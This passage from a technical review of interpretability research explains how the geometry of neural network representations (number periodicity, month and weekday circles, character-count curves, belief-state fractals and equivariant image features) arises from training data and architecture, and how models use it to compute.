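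The LSTM, an older recurrent design, had more power at period 10 than the transformer, yet its kappa was at chance for every divisor tested. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw frequencies, which suggests that its number vectors contain little else. Along the direction that best separates last digits, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. The LSTM had fewer parameters than the other models, but this probably doesn't explain its failure, since versions with 4 and 12 layers both failed. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, kappa rose to 39 for last digits and 85 for odd and even.

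Word2vec trained on the same tokens reached only 29.3. Simple co-occurrence therefore carries some information about last digits, but a transformer extracts far more from the same text.

Separable classes also seem to matter for arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found that the model trained on the original text learned addition faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. But resampling also destroys everything else a model could learn about numbers, so this is weak evidence. In a better test, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, fine-tuned partly trained OLMo-2 models on two-digit addition, with an extra loss that pulled the number vectors towards a chosen shape. The full helix raised accuracy on new sums by 10 to 30 percentage points. A shape with the spikes but without separable classes lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points. A loss that encouraged only separable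 classes gave 25 to 42 per cent of the helix's gain, so the regular arrangement of the helix helps as well.

### Training on sums alone

Models can also acquire decimal classes without any ordinary text, but only if the tokenizer splits the numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token. It developed no spikes and reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, with frequent errors of one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54 per cent, but 100 per cent when it started with fixed embeddings from a model trained on text. So training on addition did not produce the decimal periods, but the smaller model could use them when the embeddings supplied them.

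Fu and colleagues compared two addition tasks in transformers that had never seen text. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, both optimizers produced sharp spikes in the spectrum and almost perfect classes modulo 2, 5 and 10. With numbers of up to three digits, each a single token, the spectrum depended on the optimizer and the random seed, and kappa stayed near chance. AdamW found a general solution with one seed but not with the other.

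The difference comes from carrying. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the model must first add 456 and 800, write 256 and carry 1. The last three-digit group of the answer is therefore the remainder when the sum is divided by 1,000 (the modulus), whose divisors include 2, 5 and 10. Sums below 1,000 need no carry between groups, so nothing in the data favours 1,000 over 1,111 as the modulus.

Fu and colleagues also trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The decimal classes appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This comparison is cleaner because the task is the same. However, with a token for nearly every six-digit number, each token also appears in far fewer training examples.

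Hong and colleagues found a related effect in models trained on text mixed with sums. Their model reached 90 per cent accuracy 6.6 times sooner after they switched to a tokenizer with one token per digit, and the helix added little once they had made that change. The helix apparently helps by supplying the place values that whole-number tokens don't show.

The most direct evidence that notation determines the periods comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained models on six-digit addition in three bases.

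| Base | Divisors with separable classes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

Writing the numbers in base 15 replaced the classes for 2 and 10 with classes for 3 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies.

They explain the exception with the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 2 and 5 have no common factor, the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5 together determine the last decimal digit. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A network can therefore add modulo 10 by adding modulo 2 and modulo 5 separately. The same method works for 15, which is 3 times 5, but not for 16, whose only prime factor is 2.

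This is plausible but not yet well tested, since it rests on one failed case, base 16. The last digit in base 16 still shows whether a number is even, so the data contained classes that the network did not learn. Testing other bases that are powers of a single prime, such as 8 and 9, would show whether 16 is typical.

### What the data fix and what they leave open

The data determines the periods. In models trained on text, the periods stay the same when the architecture or optimizer changes, and in models trained on multi-token sums they follow the base, at least for bases 10 and 15. But the text does not determine whether the waves with decimal periods have their own directions or share them with larger variations, which affects whether the last digit is readable. The Gram matrices of two models can therefore have the same power at every frequency but give different distances between individual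 numbers.

More training may close much of this gap. In the 300-million-parameter transformer, the spikes and the classes grew together smoothly. Fu and colleagues also probed eight finished models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Kappa was above 98 for 2, 5 and 10 in all of them, including two based on Mamba. The differences between architectures after 10 billion tokens may therefore partly reflect how fast each one learns. The plain LSTM may be an exception, but nobody has trained it for long enough to know whether it would catch up.

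The fully trained models still differ on divisors that share no factor with ten. Kappa for remainders modulo 3 was at chance in GPT-2, 34 in Llama-3.2-1B and nearly 100 in Llama-3-8B. For remainders modulo 7, only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly above chance, at 84. These classes have no special role in decimal notation, and whether a model learns them seems to depend on its size and training.

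## Calendar arithmetic: whether a model computes with the circle it contains

A model could add four months by rotating 120 degrees on the month circle, which takes November to March without any special treatment of the new year. The small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition do calculate with such rotations. But word counts alone can produce the circle, so a language model could have it and still do calendar sums in some other way. Examining the vectors is enough to show that a geometry is present, but to show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change a vector's position in the geometry and check that the output changes accordingly.

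### Moving a day around the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises each direction used, and most points on a circle would need both directions if the dictionary had only two for the circle's plane. An autoencoder therefore tends to learn many similar directions in that plane. Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the vectors from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, one gave a circle of days of the week and another a circle of months.

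They then tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekday problems correct, out of 49 | Month problems correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. GPT-2 has both circles but can do neither task.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the first five principal components of the starting day's vector. They replaced the day's position on this circle with another day's position and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer scores almost as much as replacing the entire vector. At Mistral's eighth layer, the new answer outscored the old one by 2.58 on average, and by 2.01 when the circle came from the autoencoder. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle,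 the answer depended mainly on the angle.

These experiments show that the models get the starting day or month from the circle's plane, but not that they add by rotating. The researchers edited the vector at the starting day's token, before the model had combined the day with the number of days to add. A model that found Thursday on the circle, converted it to the number 4 and added 2 would respond to the edits in the same way as a model that rotated.

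### Six plus August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues concluded that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

The model's errors already suggest that it adds along a number line. It was right every time when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only 55 per cent of the time when the sum was larger. If the model rotated around a circle, going from December to January would be no harder than going from June to July. Larger sums tend to involve larger offsets, which could explain part of the difference, but the model also made errors on short steps across the new year, such as two months after December.

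To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one variable in the problem, such as the starting month. If the directions for the starting month are correct, copying the values along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. At the last token, just before the MLP (the part of each block that works on each position separately) of layer 18, these swaps produced the predicted answer 93 per cent of the time for the starting month and 98 per cent for the offset. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer worked 85 per cent of the time. The answers to ordinary sums also appeared at this point. Yet probes did not reliably find a circle at the last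 token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined its inputs.

The most convincing experiment tests whether the model computes 14 before it answers February. The researchers copied the directions that encode the answer from month problems into unrelated sums, such as "a + b =". If the model had rotated around a twelve-month circle, those directions would no longer distinguish 2 from 14. But Llama produced the month problem's sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting 114 as 14, and the edit never made it more likely to name a month. Even when Llama had answered the month problem wrongly, the correct sum appeared 63 per cent of the time, so many of its errors seem to come from converting the sum to a month. When the researchers instead copied the contents of "6 + 8 =" into a month problem, the model answered February about as often as it solves such problems unaided.

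The model represents the sum with waves that have the same decimal periods models use for ordinary numbers. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, but a wave with period 20 can. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these waves on ordinary addition, then used them to steer the model's answers to month problems. Setting the waves to their values for 6, for example, generally moved the answer towards June. But the steering required waves ten times their normal size and failed on some prompts, so these waves probably don't carry the whole sum.

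The researchers also identified 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, that write to the answer's directions. The table below gives accuracy in per cent, with offsets of up to one full cycle for the calendar and clock tasks.

| Task | Unaltered model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |
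| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |

Each neuron's activity varies periodically with the sum, and the neuron writes to the plane for the same period. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a signal that mainly reflects the starting time by one that mainly reflects the offset. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, a network can combine such products to get the wave for a sum. The model therefore rotates around decimal circles rather than the calendar circle.

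The results are less consistent for weekdays, possibly because weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbers. Llama seemed to treat Monday as 5 in the copying experiments, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The study covers only one model and does not explain how the model converts 14 to February. The circle that appears in layers 22 to 25 could take part in that conversion.

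### Training the decimal circles

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned the same model on month problems with sums up to 24 and tested it on sums up to 96. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 71.9 per cent. The fine-tuning rewarded only correct month answers, but it also made the decimal waves more regular. The fit of the decimal periods to ideal circles (R²) rose by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods.

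Todd and colleagues then trained another copy only to make the decimal circles for the starting month and the offset more regular, without rewarding correct answers. This copy reached 73.3 per cent accuracy. Copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy to only 37.3 per cent, but copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. The training must therefore have improved something outside the circles it targeted, so the gain does not prove that irregular circles had caused the errors.

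### Steering along a curve

The weekday circle also appears in a dispute about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue that representation geometry is "not merely incidental". They gave Llama 3.1 8B calendar problems, averaged its layer-28 vectors for each answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

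When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the vector along the first curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they added up the outputs' distance from the second curve along the path. For weekdays the total was 0.34 when steering along the curve and 0.93 in a straight line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched for vectors that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs, and those they found lay closer to the fitted curve than to a straight line.

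These results show that the curve is a good path for controlling the output, but not that the positions between days mean anything to the model. Gupta and colleagues found that whether they do depends on where one steers. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 changed the output in seven steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly.

At layer 28 of 32, the vector at the last token already encodes the answer, and little processing remains before the model scores the possible next tokens. Moving from Monday's vector towards Tuesday's gradually lowers one score and raises the other, so the probabilities change smoothly. This could happen however the model calculated the answer. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can pull a vector between two days towards the nearer one. The difference between steps and smooth change did grow from layer to layer.

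The two edits also affect different parts of the problem. On the prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues, steering the weekday token gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but this fell to zero by layer 22. Steering the answer position had no effect until layer 18 and worked 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. This fits the finding that Llama does the addition at layer 18. Earlier edits change the starting day, and later ones change an answer the model has already computed. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments manipulate outputs directly, not the intermediate steps.

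### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the vector near the end of the network. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. For changes along the ring, from one day towards the next, sensitivity was 3.7 times as high between days as at them in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The spokes are therefore quite faint except for changes along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL they are weak even for those.

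The test with times of day is easier to interpret. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's vector slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. If it did, the hours of one day should cover about a seventh of the circle, or 51 degrees. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved Llama's vectors by at most 6.3 degrees from the day's average position, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vectors about as far as clock times did.

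They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the representation of the day halfway to that of a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering the same distance off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours. Llama represents the time of day in a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays.

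When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the vectors inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the ring towards the other day. The gaps between days therefore stayed empty in this case too.

The spokes are evidence against reading the circle as a continuous scale, at least for weekdays. Weekdays are separate items, and Gupta and colleagues note that a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. The spokes don't rule out arithmetic by rotation, because turning the circle by a whole number of sevenths takes every day exactly to another day. The evidence against rotation comes from the addition experiments.

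### A curve that does the calculation

Character counting is a clearer case of a model calculating with a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit.

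The average vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a rippling curve, and six dimensions contain 95 per cent of their variance. Removing these dimensions hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters so far and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the representation of 42 with that of another count changed whether the model broke the line.

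Like the edits to the weekday circle, these show only that the model uses the information in the curve. But Gurnee and colleagues also found the operation that uses its shape. An attention head applies separate matrices to the current token's vector and an earlier token's vector, and their inner product determines how strongly it attends to the earlier token. Certain heads rotate the curve for character counts relative to a similar curve for line widths. In a simplified version, count i lies at angle ωi on a circle and width k at angle ωk. Rotating the count by a further angle ωε makes the inner product

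cos[ω(k − i − ε)]

which is largest when ε characters remain on the line. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where the line is nearly full.

In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width directions was at most about 0.25. One head's matrices brought it close to 1, aligning each count with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91,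 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Todd and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its three dimensions greatly increased line-break errors, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. Training only the helix to be more regular reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But as with the months, copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9.

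### From the origin of a shape to its use

The explanation for the counting curve's ripples uses almost the same algebra as the one for the month circle. Gurnee and colleagues start with an ideal table in which each point on a circle is similar only to its neighbours, and keep the five leading eigenvectors, which produces a rippling curve. Their table represents what is required to tell many counts apart in few dimensions, whereas the table for months comes from word counts. A shift-symmetric table gives waves in either case, so one cannot tell from the shape alone whether it came from the statistics of text or the requirements of a task.

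Word counts are enough to produce the month circle, so finding it in a model is only weak evidence that the model does arithmetic by rotation. A model could still use a circle that comes from text statistics. The decimal circles also come from how people write numbers, and Llama does use them to add months. The data can produce both kinds of circle but don't determine which one the model will use to calculate. Llama may use the decimal circles because it already needs them for ordinary sums, though nobody has tested this by changing how much arithmetic the training text contains.

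The statistics could still help predict where a model will fail. Todd and colleagues suggest that geometry should be most distorted for values that are rare in the training data. Llama's errors were indeed most frequent for large month offsets and long lines. These are probably rare in text, but Todd and colleagues did not measure how often they occur.

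## Hidden-state processes: geometry predicted from the data source and altered by attention

The earlier cases concern arrangements of items, such as months or numbers. Another line of work uses the random process that generates a text to predict an arrangement of contexts, with one point for each sequence the network might have read so far.

### A source with three hidden states

A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. The standard example is Mess3, which has three states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays in the same state. It then emits its current state's token with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two tokens, each equally likely. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, it stays in the same state 70 per cent of the time and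 emits the matching token 60 per cent of the time.

An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the current hidden state. The best possible predictor therefore tracks a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The three probabilities add up to 1, so a belief state is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

Suppose the observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees A. The three states emit A with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so by Bayes' rule the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). When the observer then sees B, it first accounts for a possible change of state between the two tokens. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48, and the other two become 0.26 each. Multiplying by the probability that each state emits B gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Dividing by their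 sum, 0.304, gives the new belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

Each token therefore applies a fixed map that shrinks the triangle towards one corner. Every context ends in A, B or C, so the set of reachable beliefs consists of three shrunken, distorted copies of itself. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on, which makes the set a fractal.

Relabelling Mess3's states and tokens together leaves the process unchanged. In a static embedding, this symmetry would put the three tokens at the corners of an equilateral triangle. It also makes the fractal threefold symmetric, but the fractal's finer detail comes from Bayes' rule and the values of x and α.

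### The fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, including on the 80 per cent of contexts left out of the fit. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

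This result does not determine the Gram matrix, because a linear map can stretch and tilt the geometry. Mess3 also has a weakness as a test, because its beliefs and its next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. With the values above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state 1. A network that represented only its next-token probabilities would therefore show the same fractal.

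Shai and colleagues also tested a second process that avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. No two tokens are correlated, so an explanation based on pair counts predicts no geometry. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. But the geometry appeared only when the researchers concatenated the activations from all the layers.

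### Why the prediction leaves out the network

The prediction comes from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction. If two contexts give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for some later one, a predictor that treats them as the same will eventually predict worse than it could. An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish all contexts that give different probabilities for future tokens, as the belief state does. The argument depends only on the data source and the goal of prediction, so it should apply to any architecture that predicts well enough.

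This requirement is a theorem for recurrent networks, because their hidden state is all they keep of the past. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis for transformers. Optimal prediction also does not require a linear encoding. They cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory specifies which information a network needs, but the evidence that training stores it in a linearly readable form is empirical.

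### What attention can add up

Bayes' rule is recursive, since the effect of a new token depends on the belief before it arrived. The first attention layer of a transformer can't work this way. An attention head computes a weighted sum of value vectors, which are the vectors it copies from the tokens in the context. In the first layer, a token's value vector depends only on that token and its position, not on the tokens before it.

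Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The principal components of the activations showed the expected fractal after the MLP, but a different fractal between the attention layer and the MLP.

To explain the second fractal, the researchers changed the equation for optimal prediction so that each token contributes separately. Let π be the starting belief, b(z) the belief after seeing only token z, and T the table of probabilities for moving between hidden states. The constrained belief after d tokens is

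r = π + Σₛ [b(zₛ)Tᵈ⁻ˢ − π], with s running from 1 to d

Each bracket is the correction the observer would make after seeing only one token. Multiplying by T accounts for the moves since that token. In Mess3, each move shrinks the correction by a factor of 1 − 3x, the only eigenvalue of T other than 1.

For the context AB, B's correction is (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). A's correction was (0.267, −0.133, −0.133), and one move multiplies it by 0.55, leaving (0.147, −0.073, −0.073). Adding both corrections to π gives the second row of the table.

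| Context | Full Bayesian belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| AB | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) |
| A long run of A | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) | (0.926, 0.037, 0.037) |

The constrained rule is overconfident after a run of A because it counts every A as if it were the only evidence.

If attention computes this sum, the network's weights must satisfy several conditions. Piotrowski and colleagues derived these conditions and compared them with a trained transformer.

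| Part of the network | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The weight on a token falls by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, whatever the tokens are | Close match |
| Value vectors | One direction per token, towards the corners of the triangle, with lengths that compensate for differences in attention | Close match |
| Token embeddings | Parallel to the value vectors, with specified lengths | Close match, except for the wrong sign at the first two positions |

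The researchers can't yet explain the wrong signs. The successes are also not entirely independent predictions, because the researchers had noticed the decay in attention before they derived it, and the predicted lengths depend on the measured attention weights.

The predicted fractal matched the intermediate activations well for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range. The paper leaves the cause open, but the algebra suggests a reason. At α = 1/3 the tokens carry no information about the state. Near that value they are weak evidence, and the constrained sum is the first-order approximation to Bayes' rule. When tokens are more informative, their evidence overlaps more, so a sum that accounted for the overlap would predict better.

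The most convincing test uses values of x above 1/3, where 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process must leave its state at every step, so an A one step ago makes state 1 less likely now, and an A two steps ago makes it more likely. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this alternation. Two heads with opposite value vectors can, if one handles even distances and the other odd ones. As predicted, transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and performed worse. Transformers with two heads recovered the full geometry, and their heads split the even and odd distances as predicted, which extra capacity alone would not explain.

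An architectural constraint can therefore be a further premise in the derivation. The data source and the goal of prediction give the full Bayesian geometry. Adding the premise that the first layer must sum separate contributions from the tokens gives the intermediate one. However, Piotrowski and colleagues assume that attention computes this particular sum and check the consequences, without proving that training must find it. They also have no equation for how the MLP transforms the intermediate fractal into the full Bayesian one. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first two principal components after the MLP hold only 77 per cent of the variance, and a third, which a flat triangle does not account for, raises this to 98 per cent.

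### Recurrent networks

If the final geometry depends only on the data source, recurrent networks should learn it too. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks on Mess3 and on two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. One of these two, the Bloch Walk, produces an ordinary random sequence drawn from four tokens, but its simplest description uses the mathematics of a single quantum bit. The belief states for the Bloch Walk fill part of a disc, rather than part of a triangle as in Mess3.

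All four architectures learned essentially the same geometry for each process, while untrained networks did not show it. For transformers and LSTMs, the cosine similarities between activations, measured after a fitted linear map, matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. The map can change angles, so the raw angles in the two networks could still differ.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, generated each sequence from a new five-state model and began it with a description of that model. Transformers and Mamba came close to the exact Bayesian answer, but LSTMs failed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs cannot update beliefs about a state that changes over time. This conclusion is too broad, because the LSTMs in the other study did update such beliefs for Mess3. The results probably differ because an LSTM can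 store the update rule for one fixed process in its weights, but here it had to read a new rule from each sequence.

The geometry also depends on the training objective. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model. These networks observe no tokens, so they have no belief state to update. Their activity instead moved along closed orbits.

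### Several hidden processes at once

Real text presumably depends on many hidden variables at once. Two independent three-state processes have nine joint states, so a belief about both needs eight free numbers in general. If the two beliefs remain independent, four numbers are enough, two for each process.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks into a single stream with 432 tokens. The token labels did not show that each token had five parts. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the transformer's activations, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A wider network, with room for the joint representation, gave similar results.

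Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens at random. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so a factored representation loses information. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and with heavy noise they later expanded again. Optimal prediction can't explain the early collapse, which the researchers attribute to a bias in the architecture. But recurrent networks partly shared the preference for a factored representation, so it may come from gradient descent, which also learns the largest patterns first in the simplified theory of word embeddings.

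### From toy processes to language models

Balcells and colleagues gave six open-weight language models, without further training, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the hidden state from the models' activations, with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted these beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities could. Changing the belief encoded in the activations moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. But every belief includes a next-token prediction, which alone could have caused this effect.

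These experiments concern the geometry of beliefs rather than of concepts such as months. To connect the two, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary-looking text while steering the model along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. A new 110-million-parameter transformer, trained only on this text, learned to track the active direction. A linear probe identified that direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer.

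The model's average vectors for the eight states also showed a ring. Tokens just after a switch could carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so Jerpelea recomputed the averages from text before the first switch. The ring then disappeared from the top two principal components, but a plane fitted to the true order still explained 38 per cent of the variance. This is modestly above the average of 2/7, or 29 per cent, across all 2,520 possible orders, but the true order scored highest. In a control model trained on text where the active direction could jump to any other, the same order ranked near the middle.

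Changing the transitions in the data therefore changed the arrangement of the states. This does not show that tracking beliefs created the ring. Word-pair counts might also produce it, because words typical of neighbouring states appear close together in the text.

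## Image classifiers: rotated and mirrored copies of one feature

Rotating, mirroring, enlarging or recolouring a photograph usually leaves its subject recognisable. If such changes also leave the statistics of the training images roughly the same, an image classifier might develop matching symmetries among its units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found many such symmetries in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Many of its units detect transformed versions of the same pattern, and a set of such units is called a feature family.

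| Change to the image | Examples | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Detectors for edges, lines and curves | Mostly early layers |
| Left-right mirroring | Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Middle layers |
| Enlargement | Circle detectors | Small circles early, large ones later |
| Change of hue | A spot of one colour surrounded by the opposite colour | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |

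The curve detectors are the best-studied family. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined ten of them in a layer called mixed3b, using natural images and artificial curves. Each detector responds most strongly to curves facing one direction. As the curve turns away from that direction, the response falls to around zero at about 45 degrees, while a neighbouring detector's response rises.

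A less obvious family of units responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen of these units in the layer before mixed3b. They also found similar families in three other convolutional networks, each about 30 per cent of the way through its network.

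Some families have a more complicated symmetry. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors repeat every 180 degrees. Colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and angle. Swapping the two hues has the same effect as rotating the detector by half a turn, so hue and angle don't vary independently. Other families, such as detectors for dogs with short and long snouts, don't correspond to a mathematical group.

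### What convolution supplies

In a convolutional network, the translated copies of each feature come from the architecture. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position and must learn such copies. Olah and colleagues note that its first layer contains similar edge detectors at many positions. (Why each one covers only a small part of the image is a separate question.)

Convolution does not tie a filter's weights to those of its rotated or mirrored copies. Olah and colleagues also trained a network that does tie the weights of rotated copies. Half its units were in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half were invariant to rotation. It classified images badly because they had not tuned it, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur. The same features therefore seem to be useful whether or not the architecture supplies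 the copies, although the researchers judged the resemblance by eye.

### Weights between two families

Take four curve detectors in an early layer, facing 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and four in a later layer facing the same ways. Let x list the early responses and let W be the table of weights, so that the later units compute Wx before the ReLU. A quarter turn of the image passes each early response to the next detector. We can write the new list as Px, where P shifts a list by one place. If the later family is also equivariant, its responses must shift in the same way:

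W(Px) = P(Wx)

This holds for every x only if W(i+1, j+1) = W(i, j). Each weight then depends only on the rotation from one detector to the other, and W is circulant, like the table for the months. Mirror symmetry would also give 90-degree clockwise and anticlockwise rotations the same weight.

Olah and colleagues found approximately this pattern between two sets of four curve detectors. Each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. The table below shows the same pattern with invented numbers.

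| Later detector | Early 0° | Early 90° | Early 180° | Early 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 90° | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 180° | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 270° | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1 |

Suppose a curve at 0 degrees produces early responses of 1, 0, 0.3 and 0. The 0.3 is an "echo", a weak response to a curve facing the opposite way, which Cammarata and colleagues observed in the curve detectors one layer before mixed3b. Multiplying by W gives 0.82, −0.26, −0.30 and −0.26. The ReLU then leaves 0.82, 0, 0 and 0, which removes the echo, as happens in the real mixed3b detectors. Rotating the image by a quarter turn changes the result to 0, 0.82, 0 and 0.

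The eigenvectors of W are waves of the same kind as those for the months. The constant wave has eigenvalue 0, the waves with one cycle per full turn have eigenvalue 1.6, and the wave with two cycles has eigenvalue 0.8. The weights therefore remove any response common to all orientations and most strongly amplify the difference between opposite directions.

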